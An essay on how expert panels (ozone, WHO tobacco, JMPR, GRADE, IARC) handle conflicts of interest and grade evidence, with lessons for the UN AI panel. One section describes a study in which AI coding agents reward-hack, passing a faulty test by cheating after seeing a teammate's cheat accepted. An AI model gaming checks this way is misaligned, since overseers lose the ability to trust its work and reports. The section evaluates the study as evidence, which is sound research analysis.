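Giving company experts seats on an AI panel would not reproduce what happened on the ozone committees. Ozone committee members could try a competitor's substitute in their own factories. AI developers are also fierce rivals and can test one another's released models, but they know little about unreleased ones. Company experts could be more useful on questions of feasibility. If one developer called a safeguard impractical, an expert from a company that already used it could disagree, much as the makers of CFC-free spray cans could.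 Where no developer would gain from a better answer, the panel would need evidence from outside the industry, as the ozone panel did on feedstocks.

The UN AI panel will have to decide how to treat findings such as METR's. If it followed IARC and used only public evidence, it would have to set aside much of what METR considered most informative. If it read the evidence in confidence, as JMPR does, it would need the companies' consent, and readers would have to trust the panel as they now must trust METR.

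The EU's register of studies might be easier to copy, because it requires companies to disclose that a study exists before any dispute over publishing its contents. Developers could register each major safety test before running it, and evaluators could then ask about any that were never reported. The EU can enforce its register by refusing to process a company's application, but the UN panel could only ask developers to take part.

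## Conflict of interest: the tobacco industry and WHO's firewall

The ozone treaty's technology panel included company experts because governments needed their knowledge. Under the guidelines to WHO's tobacco treaty, by contrast, governments should keep tobacco company employees off any committee that sets public health policy. Governments agreed to this unusually strict rule after US lawsuits made the companies' internal files public.

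### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias an expert's judgement or reasonably appear to, so an expert can have one and still judge the evidence well. Bias is distorted judgement, and it can come from ambition or loyalty to an old theory even when no money is involved. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, treats the two as separate threats in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* and warns that allegations of either can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent.

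Holding a view is not a conflict of interest. A doctor who has concluded from the research that smoking kills would lose no income if new evidence changed her mind. Nor is past industry work a conflict once the ties have ended. A retired cigarette chemist with no company shares and no prospect of consulting work may know a great deal and have nothing to gain. Few former employees are that free of ties, so panels usually ask about past jobs too.

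The mildest remedy is disclosure, in which the expert reports the tie and stays on the panel. The panel keeps her knowledge, but readers have to guess how far to discount her opinion, and they cannot even do that if the organisation keeps her declaration private. Under recusal, she withdraws from the questions that affect whoever pays her. This works for a narrow interest, such as shares in the maker of one vaccine, but not for a tie that bears on nearly everything the panel discusses. Exclusion keeps her off the panel, so the panel loses whatever only she could have contributed.

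### What the companies' files showed

In October 1999 WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, announced an inquiry into whether tobacco companies had tried to undermine the organisation's work. Thomas Zeltner, head of the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, led the committee of four. Its report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (WHO, 2000), draws on more than 700 relevant company documents and about a dozen interviews.

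In 1988, senior Philip Morris executives met in Boca Raton, Florida, and drew up a plan to counter 26 threats to the industry, with WHO's tobacco programme at the top of the list. A company document from January 1989 includes the words "Attack W.H.O."

Tobacco companies did much of their work against WHO through third parties. The International Tobacco Growers' Association claimed to speak for farmers, but a British American Tobacco document called it a "front for our third world lobby activities". The companies also lobbied delegates from developing countries, telling them that tobacco control was a rich country's concern. A later article, *WHO says tobacco industry "used" institute to undermine its policies*, describes similar findings about the International Life Sciences Institute, a scientific body with official links to WHO. The institute received $40,000 from a Philip Morris vice president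 in 1993.

The companies also had paid consultants inside the WHO system. Paul Dietrich, an American lawyer, wrote newspaper articles attacking WHO's priorities and in 1990 joined a committee of the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas. The files indicate that he billed British American Tobacco a monthly fee during at least part of his time on the committee. A company employee credited him with persuading the regional office to drop tobacco from its priorities for a year. An official at the office said he had no such influence, and Dietrich denied that the industry had ever paid him for his work.

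Philip Morris also planned to limit WHO's funding from private sources. The committee wanted to know whether companies had caused the tobacco programme to lose outside money in the early 1990s, but it could not find out because WHO had destroyed many of the files and could not easily locate the rest.

### A consultant at the pesticide meeting

One of the most detailed episodes concerns the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), which later assessed glyphosate. Tobacco growers relied on fungicides called EBDCs, which break down into a chemical called ETU. In a US government study, 48 of 50 female mice on the highest dose of ETU developed liver tumours, compared with 4 of 50 given none. In 1989 manufacturers withdrew the fungicides from American tobacco and many food crops, and the US Environmental Protection Agency called ETU a probable human carcinogen. CORESTA, the tobacco industry's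 research organisation, wanted JMPR to reach a more lenient conclusion. If JMPR found no safe dose, manufacturers might stop making the fungicides altogether.

CORESTA hired Gaston Vettorazzi, who had run JMPR's secretariat at WHO until 1988, and agreed in 1990 to pay him $70,000 to review the chemicals' safety. Tobacco company scientists edited his drafts, though not always to make the chemicals look safer. One from Philip Morris told him he had been too definite in saying ETU was not carcinogenic. In January 1992 CORESTA's board allowed him to give the reviews to JMPR on condition that nobody mentioned CORESTA.

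It then paid him nearly $100,000 for a contract that included working for WHO on pesticide reviews. The office was short of money and welcomed the help, and its head, John Herrman, did not ask who was paying. He told the inquiry he had assumed the funders included pesticide manufacturers, which should have worried him as much as tobacco funding.

In September 1993 Vettorazzi attended the meeting that judged the fungicides. His invitation said he would attend as an international expert, not as a representative of any government or organisation. JMPR decided that ETU does not damage genes and that people can safely consume a small amount each day. Both conclusions matched Vettorazzi's reviews and contradicted the EPA's. CORESTA's board considered the outcome very positive for the industry.

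The committee could not tell whether Vettorazzi had influenced the verdict. He had no vote and was one of 15 to 20 scientists on the toxicology side. The EPA scientist who served as rapporteur did not remember him making any particular contribution. She thought the verdict reasonable by JMPR's usual methods, which give less weight than the EPA's to liver tumours in mice. The files do not suggest that he changed his scientific opinion to please his client. But his reviews were available in the meeting room, and he said WHO had also sent them to the scientist who drafted the working paper. WHO no longer had the working papers, and nobody had kept minutes. The committee therefore recommended an independent review of the pesticides.

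Herrman said WHO had no disclosure rules for such advisers at the time. A rule would have forced Vettorazzi either to reveal his client or to lie, but it might not have kept him out. Even after learning the truth, Herrman did not think the funding of the reviews was a big issue, because he saw them as factual summaries.

The wider inquiry had similar gaps, and the evidence that companies tried to subvert WHO is much stronger than the evidence of what they changed. The committee's documents came from lawsuits about the companies' conduct in the United States, and few dated from after 1995. The committee also acknowledged that companies might have claimed credit for opinions people already held. It found no sign that a multi-million-dollar campaign against a passive-smoking study by IARC, WHO's cancer agency, had changed the results, although the companies did persuade journalists to report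 that the study had found no added risk. The committee thought it "reasonable to believe" that the industry's efforts had caused significant harm, but it inferred this from the number of attempts and the successes it could identify.

### The firewall

WHO's member states cited the inquiry's findings in a resolution while they were negotiating the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. The treaty took effect in 2005 and had 183 parties by March 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). Article 5.3 requires parties to protect tobacco policy from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in accordance with national law. In 2008 the parties adopted WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which recommend ways to meet this binding requirement.

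Their premise is that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Cigarettes are addictive and kill people who use them as intended, so a policy that succeeds in stopping people smoking also deprives the companies of customers. The main rules follow from this:

- **Contact.** Officials should deal with the industry only as far as they strictly must in order to regulate it.
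- **Transparency.** Necessary meetings should take place in public where possible, and governments should disclose records of them.
- **Partnerships.** Governments should refuse voluntary agreements, industry codes offered in place of laws, help with drafting legislation, and company-run youth education.
- **People.** Officials should accept no gifts and sell any tobacco shares. Nobody who works for the industry, or for a group that furthers its interests, should sit on a body that sets health policy.

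The guidelines apply equally to state-owned tobacco companies. They also say that payments create a conflict even if nobody promises a favour in return, which would cover Vettorazzi's arrangement whatever he believed about ETU.

This firewall excludes the companies' people but still lets governments collect information from the companies. Governments should require the firms to report production, revenue, marketing and lobbying, and should penalise false answers. A health ministry therefore does not need a company employee on its committee to learn about the company's business.

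Governments follow the guidelines unevenly. Civil society groups use public information to score them on 20 questions based on the guidelines. STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), from a network that monitors the industry, reports that among 90 countries with updated reports, scores had worsened in 46 and improved in 34 since the previous edition. Common failings included accepting donations from tobacco companies and letting them take part in policymaking. STOP's *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate* (2025) adds that companies offered officials paid trips to their facilities and some lawmakers proposed bills on the industry's behalf.

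New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd in two years. Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* (2025) attributes this to a tax cut that benefited Philip Morris, the repeal of a law meant to create a smoke-free generation, and people moving between politics and lobbying. The repeal shows policy became friendlier to the industry, but a government could make that choice without improper influence. The scorers also support strict tobacco control, and they can find less evidence of interference when a government is secretive. The index is better evidence that governments break the guidelines than of how much influence the companies have.

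### Should the firewall cover other industries?

WHO itself is less strict with most companies. In 2016 its member states adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which bars WHO from engaging with the tobacco and arms industries. For other businesses, WHO assesses the risks of each proposed relationship and lists its partners in a public register. It is supposed to be particularly cautious with firms whose products or policies harm health. They can take part in some meetings and provide evidence, but private companies may not lend staff to WHO or pay for its work on norms and standards.

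Campaigners have called for stricter exclusion of alcohol, food and fossil fuel companies. They argue that these companies profit from products that do serious harm, that measures to reduce the harm would also reduce the profits, and that some of the companies have secretly tried to shape the science. They claim that disclosure and recusal are too weak against an industry that hides its ties, and they assume that governments can learn what they need without giving the companies a seat.

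Tobacco fits every step unusually well. No level of smoking is safe, so health officials have no reason to want a thriving cigarette industry. People do need food and medicines, and a government may want a company to sell a better product rather than none. Outside researchers could also establish the main danger of smoking without the manufacturers' help. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer by interviewing patients in London hospitals. The companies did have private research on nicotine that regulators would have liked to see much earlier.

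These differences weaken the case for cutting off all contact with other industries, but they matter less for deciding who should write an assessment. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, even if its products are good. A panel can take evidence from a company without letting the company's employees help interpret it.

### Company ties on the UN AI panel

Oweke counts four panel members who work mainly for large American technology firms but does not name them. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The count leaves out members with ties to companies elsewhere, such as Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops AI, and Román Orús, who co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse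 Computing. These ties do not show that any member is biased.

Governments can also create conflicts of interest. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The panel's founding resolution relies on disclosure. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that negotiators made disclosure a requirement only in the third revision. The final text from the UN General Assembly requires disclosure from candidates, and from members throughout their terms. It does not require the UN to publish the declarations, and it has no rule on recusal or company employment. It encourages the private sector to help fund the panel, which the tobacco guidelines would forbid,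 though it says contributions should be public.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep its advice impartial. Vettorazzi's invitation had similar wording about personal capacity, but he was working for CORESTA at the time.

The panel must write any further conflict rules itself. In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in its first report, which named the donors but not how much they gave. They note that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, while the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. They want the AI panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a committee like the IPCC's, with rules on recusal. If declarations are public, outsiders may notice a tie that the organisation overlooked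 or tolerated, as critics did with WHO advisers' links to drug companies after the 2009 flu pandemic.

Some campaigners think managing conflicts this way cannot work in AI. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, which is about a separate panel that advises the EU on enforcing its AI law, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that AI companies have spent so much on universities and think tanks that officials cannot "actively manage" the conflicts. If that is true, excluding people with conflicts would also be difficult. A ban on employees would be easy to apply, but a ban on everyone whose laboratory had taken company money might remove many of the people best able to judge the evidence.

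The tobacco firewall does not transfer to AI as a whole. AI has beneficial uses, and while a health ministry can exclude tobacco companies and still demand their data by law, the UN panel has no such power over AI companies. But putting company employees on the panel may not provide that data either. Their employers can forbid them to reveal what they know about unreleased models, which would leave the panel with a conflict of interest and without the evidence. Excluding them would still deprive the panel of some expertise, such as Tadesse's experience of running Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, but the resolution already allows the panel to consult outside experts informally. Future company experts could contribute that way without becoming members.

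The present members have three-year terms, so recusal is the more practical remedy for now. It would be easiest in the thematic briefs, which each cover one subject. Barral, who leads healthcare research at Google DeepMind, could recuse herself from a brief on how well developers test their own models. She would still have a conflict on medical AI if the panel were judging her employer's products. Recusal is harder in the annual report because it covers the whole field, but members could withdraw from drafting particular passages.

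Recusal from the final decision would not be enough, because Vettorazzi had no vote and could still have influenced the working paper or the discussion. The panel should also keep its drafts and record who wrote and revised each passage. JMPR did not keep such records, so its scientists could not prove that a tobacco consultant had not swayed them.

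## Evidence grading: how WHO stopped relying on expert opinion

Much of WHO's other advice came from meetings as poorly documented as JMPR's. WHO's regulations, which date from 1951, emphasised expert opinion. A department chose people who knew the subject, held a meeting and published what they agreed on.

Experts at such a meeting can be honest and well informed and still give bad advice. *Use of evidence in WHO recommendations* (Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim, 2007) cites research showing that different groups of experts reach different conclusions, and that experts can disagree with the people their advice affects. Experts also tend to review research unsystematically. Elliott Antman and colleagues showed in 1992 that most experts did not begin recommending clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks until more than a decade after the combined trial results had shown that the drugs saved lives.

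The alternative to relying on expert opinion is a systematic review, which summarizes all the studies on a question. Reviewers decide where to search, which studies to accept and how to judge them before they see the results. This makes it harder for them to drop an inconvenient study, and it lets other people repeat the search. A systematic review can show clearly that the studies are weak, but it cannot make up for that.

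### The 2007 study and WHO's response

In 2003 WHO's leadership approved internal guidelines that told departments to use systematic reviews. To find out how departments were using evidence, Oxman and colleagues interviewed directors or their delegates in 21 departments at WHO's headquarters between September 2003 and February 2004. Sixteen departments issued formal recommendations, in nearly 180 reports a year. The researchers also examined four treatment guidelines, on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and childhood illness, because good evidence was most likely to exist for treatments.

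Nearly every department relied on expert meetings. Few had commissioned a systematic review, and only one director reported grading the quality of the evidence. None of the four guidelines explicitly linked its recommendations to evidence, and three had no section on methods. One director said seeking consensus usually produced "the lowest common denominator or the views of a 'strong' person at the table". Another thought a department's advice could do no harm because top experts had written it.

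The timing makes the results look slightly worse than they were. The interviews began in the year WHO approved the new guidelines, and three of the four documents were written before then. But the directors were describing habits that went back decades, and only two planned to use the new guidelines. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, which published the study, called it "a pretty seismic event", according to ITN Online (2007).

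WHO's Director-General set up a Guidelines Review Committee the same year. The committee, made up of WHO staff and outsiders, checks each guideline twice, as a proposal and as a finished text, according to *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines*. WHO also published a handbook for panels, and according to a supplement to it (WHO, 2023), a comprehensive systematic review informs each recommendation. Panels judge the reviews' findings with the GRADE method (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

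### How GRADE works

A panel begins by framing a question in four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparison, and the outcome. For example, it might ask, "Do fewer children with severe malaria die if doctors inject artesunate instead of quinine?" "Is artesunate good for malaria?" is too vague to answer because it lacks a comparison and a specific outcome.

The panel then rates the certainty of the combined evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Evidence from observational studies, where researchers don't assign the treatment, starts at low because the people who got it may differ in other ways from those who didn't. Five problems can lower the rating.

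| Reason to lower certainty | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias: flaws in the studies could distort the results | Doctors know who received a drug and look harder for its side effects |
| Inconsistency: studies disagree and nobody can explain why | Some trials find a large benefit and others find none |
| Indirectness: the studies do not match the question | A panel advising on children has only trials in adults |
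| Imprecision: the estimate is too uncertain | The plausible range runs from benefit to harm |
| Publication bias: researchers or companies withhold unwelcome results | Companies publish the trials in which their drug worked |

Publication bias can be severe. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, describe 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration. Regulators considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36, journals published only three without presenting the results as positive.

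A panel can also raise the rating of observational evidence. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering raising it one level if the intervention more than doubles or halves a risk, and two if it changes the risk more than fivefold, because hidden differences between groups seldom produce such large effects. A panel can also raise the rating if larger doses have larger effects, but this pattern can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but researchers later realised that heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more. The full version of GRADE also allows a higher rating when the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

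Once the certainty of the evidence has been rated, the panel decides what to recommend in a separate step, weighing benefits against harms, costs and what patients value. It makes either a strong recommendation, which nearly everyone should follow, or a weak (or "conditional") one, which depends on the circumstances. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) tell panels to make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, except in special cases.

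WHO's advice on severe malaria in children is a simple example. Most of the evidence came from the AQUAMAT trial, which randomly assigned 5,425 children in nine African countries to artesunate or quinine. In the trial, 8.5% of children given artesunate died, compared with 10.9% of those given quinine, or about 24 fewer deaths for every 1,000 children. When reviewers added three smaller trials, the risk of death with artesunate was 0.76 times the risk with quinine, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 0.90.

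The evidence was initially graded high and kept that grade. Doctors knew which drug each child had received, but this was unlikely to affect whether they recorded a death. The children studied were like those WHO wanted to advise on, and even at a relative risk of 0.90 artesunate would save lives. A small unpublished trial could hardly have reversed such a large result. More children on artesunate had neurological problems when they left hospital, but most of these problems went away. In 2011 WHO strongly recommended artesunate for children.

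### What changed at WHO, and what did not

Sinclair, Isba and colleagues (2013), in *World Health Organization Guideline Development*, compared ten guidelines that the new committee had approved with ten older ones from the same departments. They used an international checklist that measures how a panel worked, but not whether its advice was right. The average score for rigour rose from 30.7% to 68.3%, and the score for handling conflicts of interest and funders' influence rose from 20.9% to 73.6%. The scorers knew which guidelines were new, but many of the improvements, such as a methods section where there had been none, are hard to attribute to bias.

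Some departments resisted. One director called the process a "monstrous bureaucracy", and others avoided the committee by labelling their guidelines as policy briefs or meeting reports.

Panels also kept giving firm advice on weak evidence. Alexander, Bero and colleagues examined 116 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014). Only 43 of the guidelines had graded both the evidence and the recommendations, and 160 of the 289 strong recommendations in those 43 were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

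In a follow-up, Alexander, Brito and colleagues judged that 73 of the 160 should have been conditional, which is about a quarter of all the strong recommendations. They found that another 25 fitted GRADE's special cases, such as a treatment that might save a dying patient who has no alternative. In 33 cases the evidence was better than the panel had said, and the remaining 29 were statements of good practice.

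In *Clinical practice and public health guidelines*, Alexander (2015) interviewed 11 panel chairs and two WHO officers who had worked on such guidelines. Some feared that governments would ignore a conditional recommendation, or wanted to meet the needs of health ministries. Others did not want to cast doubt on long-standing practices, or were sure a treatment worked whatever its formal rating. GRADE specialists who had served on the panels also blamed conflicts of interest (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2016).

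The concern about ministries is reasonable, because a conditional recommendation leaves a hard decision to officials who may have little time or expertise. But a strong recommendation on weak evidence can lead a poor country to commit money to something that does not work, and it discourages the research that would reveal the mistake.

### Does GRADE undervalue observation and mechanism?

One of Alexander's interviewees complained that much of the data in their field was observational. This is a fair complaint where trials are impossible, since nobody can randomly assign people to smoke for 30 years. Under GRADE, observational evidence on smoking and lung cancer can still be rated above low certainty, because smoking raises the risk far more than fivefold. But if a pollutant raised a risk by 20%, careful observational studies might never be rated above low certainty unless the risk also clearly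 rose with the dose. Critics made a similar objection during the dispute over masks for COVID-19.

GRADE also has no step for raising certainty when scientists understand how something works, whereas IARC counts evidence about mechanisms directly. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) call reasoning from mechanisms "less secure" than direct evidence. Their example is the misguided enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine early in the pandemic, when doctors had only indirect evidence that it might work against COVID-19.

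The same article describes a case in which laboratory evidence rightly outweighed trials. In 2020 and 2021, trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19, and WHO recommended them. When the omicron variant spread, laboratory tests showed that the drugs were much worse at neutralising it. Nobody had tested them on omicron patients, but WHO's panel concluded that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. GRADE therefore uses knowledge of mechanisms, mainly to decide whether a result still applies.

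### Grading an AI experiment

Some AI research is enough like a medical trial that its evidence can be graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is checked. The subjects were AI agents, systems that use tools and work with little human direction. Vaid gave them programming problems with one incorrect test, which a correct program would fail. He told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' work, in which software had labelled a cheating program "accepted".

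GRADE's four-part question fits this design without changes. The population is AI coding agents, the intervention is showing them a record that contains an accepted cheat, the comparison is having them work alone or with an empty record, and the outcome is cheating. Across ten comparisons, the odds of cheating were 119 times as high among agents that saw an accepted cheat, with a plausible range of 72 to 197.

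Part of the effect behind that figure may also come from the stated rules and not from the teammate's example. When Vaid merely told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record did. It is better to compare records with no accepted cheat to records with one. In gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most, one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

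The evidence can start with a grade of "high", because Vaid controlled what most agents saw and copies of one model are more alike than any two groups of patients. An exception is the paper's prominent finding that 94% of agents cheated after a live teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid did not assign those cheats, and a problem that led one agent to cheat was likely to lead the next to cheat anyway.

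There is little reason to lower the rating for risk of bias. Vaid set out the design, sample size and main outcome of each experiment in writing beforehand. Software flagged suspected cheating, and the flagged cases were then checked by language models that were not told what each agent had seen. Publication bias is harder to assess, because reviewers have nothing like the drug regulators' files to search for unpublished AI experiments, including those that developers run on their own models.

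The results differ across models. Seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model and in two small open models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Cheating also varied by problem. In networks of 256 agents, it spread on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next.

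GRADE's check for imprecision would mislead a panel here. Vaid's experiments involved 20,111 agents, but 16,129 of them were runs of gpt-5.6-luna. Doctors learn more about children in general by adding children to a malaria trial, because each child is a different person, but researchers who add runs of one model learn more only about that model. For a claim about AI models in general, Vaid's sample size is closer to eight than to 20,000.

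The evidence is also indirect for questions about ordinary work, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The grade therefore depends on how broad the panel's claim is.

| Claim about seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | Reasonable grade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| It makes gpt-5.6-luna cheat more on problems like these | High | Controlled experiments and a large effect |
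| It makes today's AI agents cheat more in ordinary work | Low | Models differ, and the tasks were artificial |
| It will make the next generation of agents cheat more | Very low | As above, and nobody has tested those models |

Another panel might reasonably rate the evidence one level higher or lower. The size of the effect cannot be used to raise the rating back up, because GRADE allows that adjustment only for observational studies.

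### When the next model arrives

Doctors can still use a malaria trial that ended in 2010 because children's bodies have not changed, though they have to watch for resistance in the parasite. An AI model may have a successor within months. The closest medical parallel is the antibody trials, whose results remained true of variants that hardly anyone caught any more. But WHO's panel knew that the drugs worked by binding to the virus, so it could use a laboratory test to judge how well they were likely to work against omicron.

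AI researchers can seldom predict behaviour from mechanism so reliably. Vaid used a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating was permitted), agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49. This supports the idea that models treat acceptance as permission, but a panel cannot infer from it how a larger or differently trained model will behave. Developers can also read the paper and train their next model to resist this effect.

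Researchers can repeat an experiment like this much faster in AI than in medicine. AQUAMAT took nearly five years, but a laboratory with access to a new model could probably rerun Vaid's main comparisons in days. An AI panel should therefore attach each grade to named models and a date, and not apply it to newer models until someone has repeated the test on them. It would also have to continually update its systematic reviews with new results, as WHO did for its COVID-19 treatment guidelines. One of the directors whom Oxman and colleagues interviewed said, "You can't develop a guideline in less than a year", but many of the models would be out of date by then.

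The UN AI panel and the International AI Safety Report would not need GRADE's final step, because neither recommends policy. Governments reading them could still make WHO's mistake of attaching strong recommendations to weak evidence. Waiting for high certainty would not solve this, because evidence about untested models will usually be of low or very low certainty.

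## Hazard and risk: IARC's cancer classifications

WHO's guideline panels rate how sure they are about the size of an effect. IARC, WHO's cancer agency, rates only how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer at all. Readers often mistake its ratings for estimates of how much danger they are in.

In the rules for its assessments, IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. Sunlight, for example, is a hazard everywhere because it can cause skin cancer, but the risk is far higher for a fair-skinned roofer in Queensland than for an office worker in Oslo, who gets much less sun. Scientists need only show that an agent can cause harm to call it a hazard, but to estimate the risk they also have to find out how much of the agent people encounter and how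 often harm follows at that level.

### How IARC reaches a verdict

About every five years, IARC asks a group of advisers what it should assess next. Anyone can nominate candidates, which include chemicals, infections and occupations such as painting. The advisers look for agents that people encounter and that some research already links to cancer, which helps to explain why IARC so rarely concludes that an agent is unlikely to cause cancer. According to *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer*, since 1971 it has classified 135 agents as carcinogenic, 98 as probably carcinogenic and 329 as possibly carcinogenic.

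For each volume, IARC recruits a new working group of scientists without conflicts of interest. It publishes the participants' names and declared interests about two months before the meeting. If the group needs an expert who has a conflict, IARC can include them as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussion and may help describe how people are exposed to the agent, but they do not write about the cancer data or help decide the classification.

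The group meets in Lyon for about eight days and judges three kinds of evidence separately. Evidence from studies of people is "sufficient" if the experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. (Confounding is a hidden difference between people exposed to the agent and people who aren't, such as heavy coffee drinkers smoking more.) The evidence is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the experts cannot rule out these other explanations, and "inadequate" if the studies are too few, too poor or too inconsistent. Animal studies get similar grades, and "sufficient" usually requires tumours in two species or in two independent studies.

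The third kind is mechanistic evidence, which concerns how the agent acts on cells and is graded strong, limited or inadequate. *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity* explains that before 2019 mechanistic evidence could only adjust a verdict the group had reached from the human and animal studies. It now has equal standing with them. The whole group then uses a rule to combine the grades for the three kinds of evidence.

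| Group | Meaning | Usual requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people | Tobacco smoking, processed meat |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. One must involve people or human cells | Red meat, glyphosate |
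| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three | Aspartame, radiofrequency fields |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else | Coffee |

IARC's groups rank agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause. An agent that causes very few cancers belongs in Group 1 if the evidence is good, and a potent one may be in Group 2B because hardly anyone has studied it. The terms "probably" (Group 2A) and "possibly" (Group 2B) do not correspond to percentages. Group 3 does not mean that an agent is safe, and often means that nobody has done the necessary research.

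### Processed meat and the 18% figure

In October 2015, a group of 22 experts considered more than 800 studies and put processed meat, such as ham and sausages, in Group 1 because there was sufficient evidence that it causes bowel cancer. Tobacco smoking and asbestos are also in Group 1, and some newspapers likened processed meat to smoking. Barnes (2015) quotes a headline claiming that processed meats "rank alongside smoking as cancer causes". Medical Xpress (2015) reports that Australia's agriculture minister called the verdict "a farce" and an American meat industry group said IARC had "tortured the data". Later that week, WHO had to explain that IARC had not told people to stop eating processed meat.

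WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a set of questions and answers dated the same day as IARC's verdict on processed meat, warned that agents in the same group are not equally dangerous. It cited estimates that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about a million from smoking.

According to the same document, each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily, about one hot dog, raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. This is a relative increase, which multiplies whatever risk a person already had by 1.18. English and Slevin (2015), in *How to interpret IARC findings on red and processed meat*, point out that many people would take the figure to mean that meat eaters have an 18% chance of getting the disease.

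To find the absolute increase, English and Slevin start from the 8.2% chance that an Australian who lives to 85 will get bowel cancer. They suppose that a quarter of Australians eat 50 grams of processed meat a day and the rest eat none. If *r* is the risk for people who eat none, then 0.75*r* + 0.25 × 1.18*r* = 8.2%. They put the lifetime risk at 7.9% for people who eat none and 9.3% for people who eat 50 grams a day. Among 1,000 people who live to 85, a daily hot dog would therefore mean about 14 more cases. By comparison, men who smoke have about 20 times the lung cancer risk of men who don't, an increase of 1,900%.

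The calculation assumes that people who eat processed meat are otherwise like people who don't, although weight, alcohol and exercise also affect the risk. It also assumes that a quarter of Australians eat processed meat daily, which is a guess, but changing that share makes little difference to the result.

A small risk can still cause many cancers if most people face it. English and Slevin cite an estimate that red and processed meat together accounted for about 2,600 Australian bowel cancers in 2010. The estimate assumes that red meat causes cancer, which IARC does not consider proven, but even half as many cases would concern a health ministry.

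### Two verdicts on aspartame

On 14 July 2023, WHO published a hazard assessment and a risk assessment of the sweetener aspartame together. IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) announced that IARC had classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. JECFA, the expert committee on food additives that WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, kept its daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An adult weighing 70 kilograms can therefore consume up to 2,800 milligrams a day. A can of diet drink contains 200 or 300 milligrams, so that adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit.

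The official explanation was that IARC and JECFA had answered different questions, which is partly right. JECFA considers how much aspartame people consume, while IARC does not. Unlike in the glyphosate dispute, the two bodies read much of the same evidence, because the European Food Safety Authority had already published many of the companies' studies.

But IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023) shows that they also judged that evidence differently, so the "different questions" explanation is incomplete. IARC's working group relied on three studies in which people who drank more artificially sweetened drinks had more liver cancer, at least in some subgroups. It accepted drinking them as a good proxy for aspartame intake, while JECFA considered this proxy a weakness and found no consistent link with any particular cancer. JECFA also stressed that the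 gut breaks aspartame down completely into three substances that ordinary foods also release, so no aspartame reaches the bloodstream. This is a reason to doubt that swallowing aspartame is a hazard at any dose.

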